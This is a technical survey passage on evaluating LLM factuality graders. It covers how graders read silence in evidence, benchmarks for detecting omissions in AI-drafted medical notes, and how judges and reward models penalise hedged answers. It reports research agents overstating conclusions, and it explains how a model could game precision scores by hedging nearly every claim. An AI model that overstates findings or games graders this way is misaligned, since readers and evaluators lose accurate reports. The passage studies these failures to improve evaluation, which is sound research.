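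The researchers attribute the 30.5% to gaps in Wikipedia's coverage. As the articles' subjects became more obscure, the insufficient share grew from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. They conclude that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects. But their method can't establish this, because an invented detail about an obscure person is unlikely to contradict anything on Wikipedia. The rule would label it insufficient, along with the true details that Wikipedia leaves out.

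The rule does prevent a grader from rejecting a true positive claim just because a source is incomplete. Its cost appears when the source is complete. Suppose the evidence is the official index of all MLConf 2024 papers, with no matching title:

| Claim | LLMpedia's rule | Coverage condition |
|---|---|---|
| A paper has "calibrated retrieval" in its title | insufficient | refuted |
| No paper has "calibrated retrieval" in its title | insufficient | supported |

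The prompt allows "supported" for claims that follow directly from the evidence, and the absence claim follows from a complete index. But the rule about unmentioned things covers "any claim", so the verifier has conflicting instructions. If the verifier correctly refuted the positive claim and explained that the index "does not mention" such a title, the code would also change the verdict to "insufficient".

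This rule probably did little harm in LLMpedia, because encyclopedia articles consist mostly of positive claims and Wikipedia pages are seldom complete. It would work poorly for checking answers to questions like "Has any trial tested this drug?", where the absence claim may be the whole answer.

### Silence in a patient's record

Chung and colleagues illustrate the "Not Addressed" label in the judge prompt for VeriFact, their patient-record checker. In their example, the claim is that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the record lists allergies to latex and cefazolin, a different antibiotic.

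That is an open-world reading of the allergy list, which makes sense if the list might be incomplete. But if a nurse had just gone through every known allergy with the patient, the list would justify the claim "The patient has no known penicillin allergy", which would still be "Not Addressed" on the open-world reading. "The patient has no known drug allergies" is false on either reading, because cefazolin is a drug.

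The judge doesn't always give the same label to claims that the evidence doesn't mention. In one published example, it labels a history of cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle) "Not Supported" and the patient's vomiting "Not Addressed", in both cases because the evidence doesn't mention them. This fits the researchers' finding that when VeriFact doesn't accept a claim, it uses "Not Supported" more often than clinicians do.

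Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats the record as the "entire scope of knowledge about the patient". But their test records, which contained intensive-care notes and reports on scans and heart tests, had no notes from other wards or outpatient clinics. A doctor's summary could therefore include correct facts that were missing from the available record.

Retrieval narrows the evidence further, because the judge receives only some of the facts in the record. One version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 70.9% of the short claims from model-written summaries when it was given five facts per claim, and on 88.8% when it was given 50. So even if a record is complete, a grader that searches it has the same limitation as the keyword search in the conference example. To justify a "no" about allergies, the judge would need the whole allergy section, not just the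 facts that best match the claim.

VeriFact doesn't look for omissions in the summary, which requires a different kind of check. Some graders for radiology reports count an unmentioned finding as normal rather than "Not Addressed".

### Verifiers that recognise only obvious gaps

A verifier with an "insufficient" label still has to learn when to use it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, show that it can learn the wrong rule from the training examples for that label, which pair claims with evidence that doesn't settle them. Developers can easily make such pairs by inserting a fixed "no evidence" message or a passage on an unrelated subject. It is harder to find a passage on the same subject that leaves the claim open.

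The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on scientific claims with different kinds of insufficient evidence. When the insufficient evidence in training was a fixed message, DeBERTa got an F1 score of 1.000 for the "insufficient" label on test examples with that kind of message, but 0.000 on related passages that didn't settle the claim. Two other small classifiers gave the same result in all five of their training runs.

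Two annotators checked the related passages because some might have supported or refuted the claim. On 54 cases that passed this check and weren't in the training data, the classifier trained on the fixed message never answered "insufficient" and gave that label an average probability of only 1.3%. Training on unrelated passages raised the share of cases it recognised as insufficient to 22%, but it wrongly answered "supported" in 57% of cases. Training on related passages that shared many words with the claim raised the share to 69%, and training on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence raised it to about 92%.

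Larger models can lose this ability too. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the checked cases, partly because it overused "insufficient". After training on the fixed message, it recognised 1%. Training on all five kinds left it at 86%, but made it much better at recognising refuted claims.

A search for evidence on an absence claim tends to find related passages that leave the claim open. For example, a search for "no trial has tested this drug" will return pages about the drug, and most won't discuss whether trials exist. A verifier trained on the easy examples would probably label many such claims supported or refuted because the passages and the claim share a subject. The main results pool positive and negated claims, so they don't show how large this effect is for absence claims.

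### Telling a model which reading to use

If a developer has chosen a reading of silence, the prompt can state it. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models follow such instructions. They used small sets of logical rules in which "not" has several accepted meanings. In one example:

- $a$ is true if $b$ is true.
- $b$ is true if $c$ is not true.
- $c$ is true if $d$ is not true.
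- $d$ is true if $b$ is not true.

Is $a$ true? Assuming that $b$ is true makes $c$ false and $d$ true, but $d$ can only be true if $b$ isn't. Assuming that $b$ is false also leads to a contradiction. The right answer depends on the reading:

| Reading of "not" | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Not $b$" holds if an attempt to prove $b$ fails | the attempt never ends |
| Statements caught in such a loop are undefined | undefined |
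| Accept $a$ if it is true in at least one consistent solution | no, since there are no solutions |
| Accept $a$ if it is true in every consistent solution | yes, since no solution contradicts it |

The researchers generated 120 rule sets and used logic programs to compute the correct answers. When the prompt named the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect on three of the readings but scored 81% on the one that allows "undefined", mainly because it labeled undefined values as false. The three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74% across the readings.

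When the correct answer was "undefined", Llama 3 8B gave a definite yes or no 74% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 32B 71%. DeepSeek's written reasoning reached "undefined" in 80% of these cases, but the model selected the matching option in only 26%. A grader that reads only the final label would miss many of those correct conclusions.

When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer on all 120 rule sets. Both gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent solution existed and all solutions agreed, a rule that matches none of the four readings. A grader whose prompt leaves out the reading can therefore give consistent verdicts based on a rule the developer never chose.

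The researchers also tested ways to improve the open-weight models' accuracy. The most effective was to have the model translate the text into formal rules and let a logic program work out the answer. On a separate set of 44 problems, this raised the best model's accuracy from 59% to 95% and the weakest model's from 49% to 74%. Asking the models to state the value of each proposition before answering helped less. Training on worked solutions raised a small model's accuracy from 41% to 91%, but did not help when the same problems were worded more abstractly.

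In these puzzles, unlike in fact-checking, the page contains all the relevant rules, so the model never has to judge whether its information is complete. The perfect scores suggest that a leading model can follow a stated reading, but they don't show that it can tell a complete source, such as a master index, from a selective one, such as a highlights digest.

### Choosing a reading for each source

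A grader has three options:

| Option | What silence means | Where it works | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | the thing doesn't exist | the verifier sees the whole of a list that someone keeps complete | over-closure |
| Open-world | nothing either way | web searches, encyclopedia pages, extracts from records | under-closure |
| Coverage stated per source | depends on what the source covers | graders that use several kinds of source | wrong or outdated coverage statements |

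The closed-world reading suits a conference index or the list of exclusions in a grant's rules. The open-world reading is the safer default for everything else, provided that nobody takes "insufficient" to mean "false". Stating coverage per source takes more work, but it is the only one of the three options that handles both the conference index and the keyword search correctly. The CROWN-QA results support this option, because the models did much better when the text described the coverage than when they had to guess. A developer who knows that a database is complete should therefore include that fact with the evidence given to the verifier.

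The example record shows why the description matters. If the nurse had gone through a fixed list of symptoms and recorded every positive answer, a record that didn't mention chest pain would support the note, but a free-text comment that mentions only fever doesn't.

A coverage statement also needs limits, including a date. Suppose a registry contains every drug trial registered in one country up to June. It can support "no trial of this drug had been registered there by June", but not "no trial has tested this drug". The narrower claim is easier to verify, as long as the extractor keeps its limits.

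Many sources are nearly complete, and the coverage condition has no place for "nearly". Probability can help here. Let $p$ be the chance that the thing exists before anyone looks, and $r$ the chance that the source would show it if it did. After finding nothing, the chance that it exists is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose 10% of the drugs in some class have been through a trial. If a registry would show an existing trial 90% of the time, finding nothing there reduces the chance that a given drug has had one from 10% to about 1.1%. If a quick web search would show it only 30% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 7.2%. The claim that no trial exists is then about 93% likely to be true, but it was already 90% likely before the search. A grader that accepted absence claims whenever they were probably true would accept this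 one with almost no evidence. The grader should instead set a minimum for $r$, which measures how well the source would have revealed a trial, and label the claim insufficient when the source falls below it.

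## Checking what an answer leaves out

A factuality grader normally starts from the claims an answer makes, so an omission gives it nothing to check. Suppose a doctor asks about drug allergies, the patient says he has none, and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. One summary of the visit makes ten true claims, including "He has no known drug allergies". Another makes only the other nine. Precision is 10/10 for the first and 9/9 for the second, so both score 1.00. If $K$ is nine or less, recall as SAFE computes it is also 1.00 for both.

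Leaving "no known allergies" out of a patient summary can matter as much as leaving out an allergy. A summary that doesn't mention allergies reads the same whether the patient has none or reacts dangerously to penicillin. If the next doctor takes the omission to mean "none", the allergic patient may get the wrong drug. If she takes it to mean "unknown", the patient without allergies may wait for treatment or get a less effective antibiotic.

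Some negatives also justify a decision. A doctor may treat chest pain as a muscle strain because the patient has none of the symptoms of a heart problem. If the note omits those negatives, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone considered a heart problem.

### Why "Is anything missing?" is a hard question

The obvious way to check for omissions is to give a judge the source and the answer and ask whether anything is missing. This is harder than finding false statements, which the judge can do by comparing the answer's words with the source. To find an omission, the judge must first work out which fact the answer should have included, without any cue from the answer itself.

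Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how much harder it is for models to check what an answer leaves out than what it includes. They gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all the words that fitted. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 when judging, but 0.26 to 0.48 when writing the list. The researchers also planted errors in answer lists and had models review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. With false alarms on correct lists subtracted, the detection rates were 30% for wrongly included items and 9% for missing ones.

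Those models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap from 0.259 to 0.008 on the tests with a simple rule, but no simple rule defines what a medical summary should contain.

### AbsenceBench: finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest version of the problem. Models receive a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and are asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases use poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to computer code). A short program that compares the two versions would solve all of them.

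These are the F1 scores of five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

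Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the task was to find inserted lines from Harry Potter, three models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. When the task was to find deleted lines, the same three scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code changes. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a grader may struggle to find a single omitted fact.

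Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because a deletion leaves no position for the attention mechanism to attend to. To test this, they replaced each deleted line with a marker reading "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where the gaps are, which would help any reader. A grader can't use this remedy because it would already have to know where the omissions are to mark them.

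A newer model has nearly solved two of the three tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. The first attempt went much worse because the model stopped following instructions on long inputs, so the researchers split the work into smaller batches and repeated the faulty ones.

On code changes, it scored 44.7 with the original prompt and 23.4 with a more general one. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines, so the remaining problem was false alarms. It listed about 13 lines per case when fewer than four were missing.

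AbsenceBench may still make omissions look easier to find than they usually are. An answer or summary rewords its source and legitimately leaves most of it out, so comparing the two line by line doesn't help.

### Notes with one known error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on medical notes that reword their source in this way. The notes imitate the output of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts.

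They couldn't use existing doctors' notes as the correct answers. An automatic audit of 98 such notes found at least one significant disagreement with the transcript in every note. The average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other, though the auditor was strict and one collection consists of deliberately brief notes. The researchers therefore started from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript, with a quotation to support each one. Three further model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia and gaps.
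2. Models used the list to correct the doctor's note, producing a "clean" version.
3. A model located every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact, and a program deleted some or all of those statements.
4. Models from two different families checked that the right fact was gone, that nothing else had disappeared and that the note still read naturally.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their lists and found 13 important facts they had left off, mostly negatives and advice on when to seek help.

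Removing a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the checks.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and the same note with one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. Those 202 came from an earlier build, which could affect the comparison between the two types, but excluding the omission pairs that also came from that build made the gap slightly wider. The main tests used 495 of the pairs.

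### Changes that mostly moved the threshold

The main measure is paired discrimination. If a judge scores the flawed note below its clean version in $W$ of $N$ pairs and gives both the same score in $E$ pairs, then

$$D = \frac{W + E/2}{N}.$$

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. A grader in actual use never has the clean version to compare with, so the researchers also measured how often each judge flagged a flawed note or a clean note when it was shown by itself.

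They tested eight judges, covering every combination of three choices: whether to check only that the note is supported or also that it is complete, whether to answer yes/no or with a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. All eight used the same GPT model with reasoning turned off. Their discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Here are four of them:

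| What the judge checks and how it answers | $D$, added or altered | $D$, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

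Adding a question about completeness to the prompt makes the judge flag four times as many notes with omissions, but also nearly four times as many clean ones (first two rows). Switching to a score reduces both rates. These changes mostly affect how often the judge flags notes overall, with little improvement in its ability to distinguish notes with omissions from clean ones.

Rewording the prompt did slightly better. The prompt for Composo's own production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%. The false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, which the researchers considered too high for practical use.

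They also tried GEPA, a program in which one model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. In the main trial, the best rewritten prompt for a whole-note judge improved discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations the program hadn't seen.

Two further results limit how far these findings extend. Allowing the GPT judge to reason raised its discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on the held-out part of the benchmark. A Gemini model using the completeness prompt with a score flagged about 20% of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of at most 3.6%. The near-total failure on single notes was therefore partly specific to the GPT model and its settings, although the Gemini model still did much better on added or altered content (0.961) than on omissions (0.683).

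The asymmetry may also be specific to models. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors, and they didn't miss omissions more often.

### Turning one open question into many small ones

Two methods worked better. Both replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of expected facts and a question about each one, such as "Does the note say that the patient has no known drug allergies?" A model can answer each of these questions by looking for a particular statement.

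The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the facts from the transcript without access to the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The next stage checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and the pipeline rechecks any fact that seems absent. It flags the note if a critical fact is still missing.

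The second is a single prompt, taken from an early GEPA run, that tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It did poorly until the researchers let the model reason. They ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two of the scores were below 10 out of 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
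| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| $D$, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a reviewer receives | the missing fact, its importance and a quotation | a score |

Neither the single prompt nor the pipeline comes close to finding every omission. The single prompt catches more and costs less to run, but a reviewer can't tell from its score what to add. The pipeline detects invented content poorly because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from its list, so it needs a separate check for unsupported claims.

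Judging each fact separately seems to matter more than having the list. On the held-out notes, giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which used a similar list and gave a verdict on each fact, reached 0.786.

Detection also depends on how a grader combines the verdicts. A note's coverage, the share of the listed facts that it contains, averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the share. With the threshold set for a 2.1% false-alarm rate, coverage detected 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate.

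The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. A separate fact-checking method with different prompts reached a similar discrimination of 0.801, which suggests that the advantage isn't specific to their prompts. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The physician is one of the paper's authors, however, which weakens this support, and no outside clinician has checked the benchmark's omission labels.

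### Which facts a short note may leave out

Some omissions are acceptable. A good note is shorter than the conversation it summarises, and a note about a sprained ankle may not need to mention allergies if the doctor prescribes nothing. A grader that required a note to include every true negative statement would reject every note.

In the benchmark, lists that were too demanding caused many false alarms. The separate fact-checking method used about 62 ungraded facts per consultation and flagged a note if any was missing, which led it to flag 98.7% of the clean notes. When the pipeline was set to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%.

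The list of expected facts therefore needs grading by importance. Fox and colleagues use these questions, in order:

1. Would a competent doctor plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, the fact is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safeguard or create a later risk? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting.
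4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

An omitted drug allergy is critical under this scheme, and so is an omitted negative finding that justifies a treatment, such as the absence of heart symptoms in the chest-pain example. The scheme's examples don't include "no known drug allergies", but that statement would probably count as critical in a note that records a penicillin prescription, and as supporting or peripheral in one where no drug is being considered.

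Grades were unreliable without written rules. Two models grading the same details independently had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With the rules, two other models had a kappa of 0.66, although they graded a different set of details.

People can still disagree with the pipeline about which facts are critical. The physician author reviewed ten facts that had triggered it and at first agreed that only one was critical, but accepted six after seeing more context. All ten were clinically relevant, so the disagreement was about how important they were.

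The list can also be incomplete. The word-list experiments show that models leave items out when they write lists, and people missed negatives when they wrote fact lists for this benchmark. If nobody puts "no known drug allergies" on the list, checking every item will not reveal that the answer omits it.

### When the fact survives in another section

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but appears elsewhere. Suppose a note has no entry under "Allergies", but its treatment plan reads "amoxicillin, as he has no known drug allergies". The note passes a check for that fact because the plan includes it, but a doctor who looks only under "Allergies" won't see it.

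The benchmark's main tests include 57 such notes. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes. Both did best when every trace of the fact was gone, in which case the single prompt flagged 53.3% of the notes.

It is debatable whether passing these notes is a mistake, since the information is still there. In 37 of the 61 such cases in the whole benchmark, it was in the assessment and plan, where a doctor reading to the end would find it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the deleted statement, which makes it easy to miss. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. They haven't tested this, and the list would need to show which section each fact belongs in.

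### Errors in notes from three AI scribes

*One note in three*, a companion study by the same team (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations involved no real patients; they were recordings with actors playing patients, simulated American visits, and scripts written for the study.

A model searched each note once for each of eleven kinds of error and once more for any other kind. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Clinicians reviewed two samples of the findings and upheld 20 of 21 in one and 12 of 12 in the other.

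The largest group, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medication. In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Other errors added information that the consultation didn't support. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could keep aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

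In another 42 findings, the note described a physical examination although none took place. These findings came from ten telephone consultations and two of the three products. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. Unlike the missing allergy status, these examinations are claims in the note, so a precision check against the transcript can catch them.

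The study counts some errors involving negatives, but not in a way that separates omitted negatives from invented ones:

- The search for reversed statements, such as a symptom recorded as denied when the patient had reported it, produced 24 verified findings.
- A group of 16 findings covers false denials of swelling or redness.
- A group of 20 combines negative answers to questions nobody asked with advice nobody gave.
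- The 143 omissions include positive and negative facts, with no separate figure for either.

Grouping the findings is a different way of sorting them than by search, so these numbers can overlap and shouldn't be added together. Several searches could also find the same error, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. In a sample of 115 notes, the review panel found a verified error in 27.8%. When one of the panel's models reviewed the same proposed errors under a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose to 96.5%.

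Because deciding that a fact should have been in the note takes judgement, the strict panel upheld only 6.1% of the candidates from the omission search, compared with 24.6% from the search for invented content. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This makes the share of errors that were omissions, 23.1%, hard to compare with the 54% to 86% reported in earlier human audits.

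The researchers also ran both omission detectors on 261 of these notes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. The original thresholds no longer worked. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the strict panel had rejected.

With a new threshold, the single prompt detected 32.2% of omissions with a 5.2% false alarm rate. The researchers didn't recalibrate the pipeline. In 34 of the 45 notes where the pipeline correctly flagged an omission, its explanation named the same missing fact as the panel, according to an approximate text match.

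## Scoring hedged statements

Leaving a possible pneumonia out of a summary is an omission. If the summary instead says "Pneumonia is possible," the grader must decide what would make that statement wrong, because it can be true whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

### Three ways to grade "Pneumonia is possible"

A grader can do one of three things with the sentence:

- discard it as unverifiable, as some extraction prompts do
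- strip the hedge and check "The patient has pneumonia"
- keep the hedge and judge whether that degree of doubt fits the evidence

Suppose a later CT scan settles the diagnosis and the grader sees the result. Among the other four claims in the example note, the record supports only the one about fever. The note's two-label precision is then:

| Treatment | Patient has pneumonia | Patient doesn't |
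|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Strip the hedge | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Judge the doubt | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The last row assumes that the grader judges the doubt against the evidence the doctor had when writing, which was an X-ray showing a shadow that might be pneumonia. If the grader used the CT scan instead, it would fault a careful doctor for not knowing the result in advance.

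It isn't always clear how a grader treats hedged answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) describes "not attempted" as including uncertain answers, but its grading prompt reserves that label for answers that admit ignorance, refuse or are too vague. A hedged correct answer could therefore be graded either correct or not attempted.

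Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, built a grader that checks whether a research report hedges its conclusions enough. It extracts the main conclusions with their qualifications intact. One agent then searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusions. A judge rates the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5.

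Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The figure was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The score penalizes only conclusions that are too strong, so a report that hedged everything would probably do well.

### EMBER: adding hedges to existing answers

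Many graders have a judge model decide whether an answer is correct, without giving it any rule for hedges. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, used a benchmark called EMBER to test how such judges react to stated confidence. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions and had GPT-4o add either an expression of certainty ("I am confident that") or one of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but"). People checked that the new versions read naturally. The judges received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer.

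These are the percentages of correct answers that each judge accepted, for the 844 correct answers written by GPT-4:

| Judge | Plain | With certainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Hedging lowered Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate by 47 points and GPT-4o's by 19, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Llama 3 8B also rejected 87% of wrong answers when they were hedged, up from 47%, so it seems to have treated hedging as a reason to reject. Hedging barely affected human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 questions was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

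A second part of EMBER has 823 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction. All five judges chose the correct response less often when only that response was hedged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The largest drop in these paired comparisons occurred with two models' ordinary outputs, where both responses, one or neither might be correct. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With expressions of uncertainty added to its responses, GPT-4o won only 22.8%, a drop of almost 36 points. The same judge had lost only 3 points on single answers from GPT-4, so it seems much more biased when it compares responses.

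EMBER added hedges whether or not doubt was justified. For example, one response expresses uncertainty about the first prime number after 50. A grader assessing whether the doubt is justified could fairly penalize that response, but a judge deciding only which response is correct should ignore the hedge.

### PolyJudge-Uncertain: a penalty that mostly disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tried to show the same penalty in other languages but got a different result. Their pilot used five questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 19 of 20 correct direct answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%).

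The researchers read the errors and found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and built a larger benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, from 320 questions. Each question appears in the four language settings with a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer has a direct and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items. GPT-4o-mini now accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

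The preference for direct wording survived when the judge compared two answers. It could also declare a tie:

| Pair | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, direct incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Hedging almost never made the judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. But when both answers were right, it nearly always chose the direct one over the hedged one, even though it could declare a tie.

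The template repair may not explain the whole difference, because the pilot was very small and the final benchmark changed a lot at once. The final test was also easy, with short answers and mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably". EMBER includes stronger hedges, such as saying that no definitive answer is possible, which a judge might mistake for a refusal.

All six judges tested, five in EMBER and one in PolyJudge-Uncertain, showed a preference for direct answers over hedged ones in comparisons. The penalty for hedging in single answers is less consistent. It depends on the judge and the wording, and can be close to zero. The two benchmarks therefore don't establish a general bias against hedging. All six models are now old, so neither benchmark shows how current judges behave.

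### Reward models prefer direct answers too

Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers, so they might be expected to share this preference. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, four of which were among the best available. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank answers in this order:

$$\text{correct} \;\ge\; \text{correct, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{incorrect, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{incorrect}$$

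The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When the correct answer was hedged, the models preferred it to an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 points (range 9 to 31). The models also usually preferred an unhedged wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, which reverses the last step of the ranking.

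This bias was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Each model's average penalty was then between −4 and 2 points, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

### What each treatment does to honest wording

If a grader strips hedges, "Pneumonia is possible" and "The patient has pneumonia" always get the same score, so hedging can't improve a model's score. If the judge or reward model also gives higher scores to direct wording, hedging lowers the score.

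Discarding hedges has the opposite problem. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. The model is sure of ten, which are all true, and doubtful about the other ten, of which five are true. Here is what happens if it hedges the doubtful ones and the grader discards them:

| | Precision | $F_1@K$ with $K = 20$ | $F_1@K$ with $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims stated directly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
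| Ten doubtful claims hedged | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Precision rewards honest hedging here, but it also rewards hedging a claim that is 95% certain, because only a direct statement risks an error. The safest policy is to state one obvious fact and hedge everything else, and then readers can no longer tell from the hedges which claims are doubtful. A recall term limits such hedging only while the answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims.

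How the extractor treats softened claims could affect published results. *Only Say What You Know* trains models on answers from which GPT-5 has removed or softened unreliable content. That editing raised the average VeriScore from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers. If the extractor skips softened claims, an answer that expresses doubt well gets the same score as one that leaves the claims out.

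### Rewards for stated confidence

Several recent training methods avoid both problems by having the model state how confident it is and scoring that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for an incorrect one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

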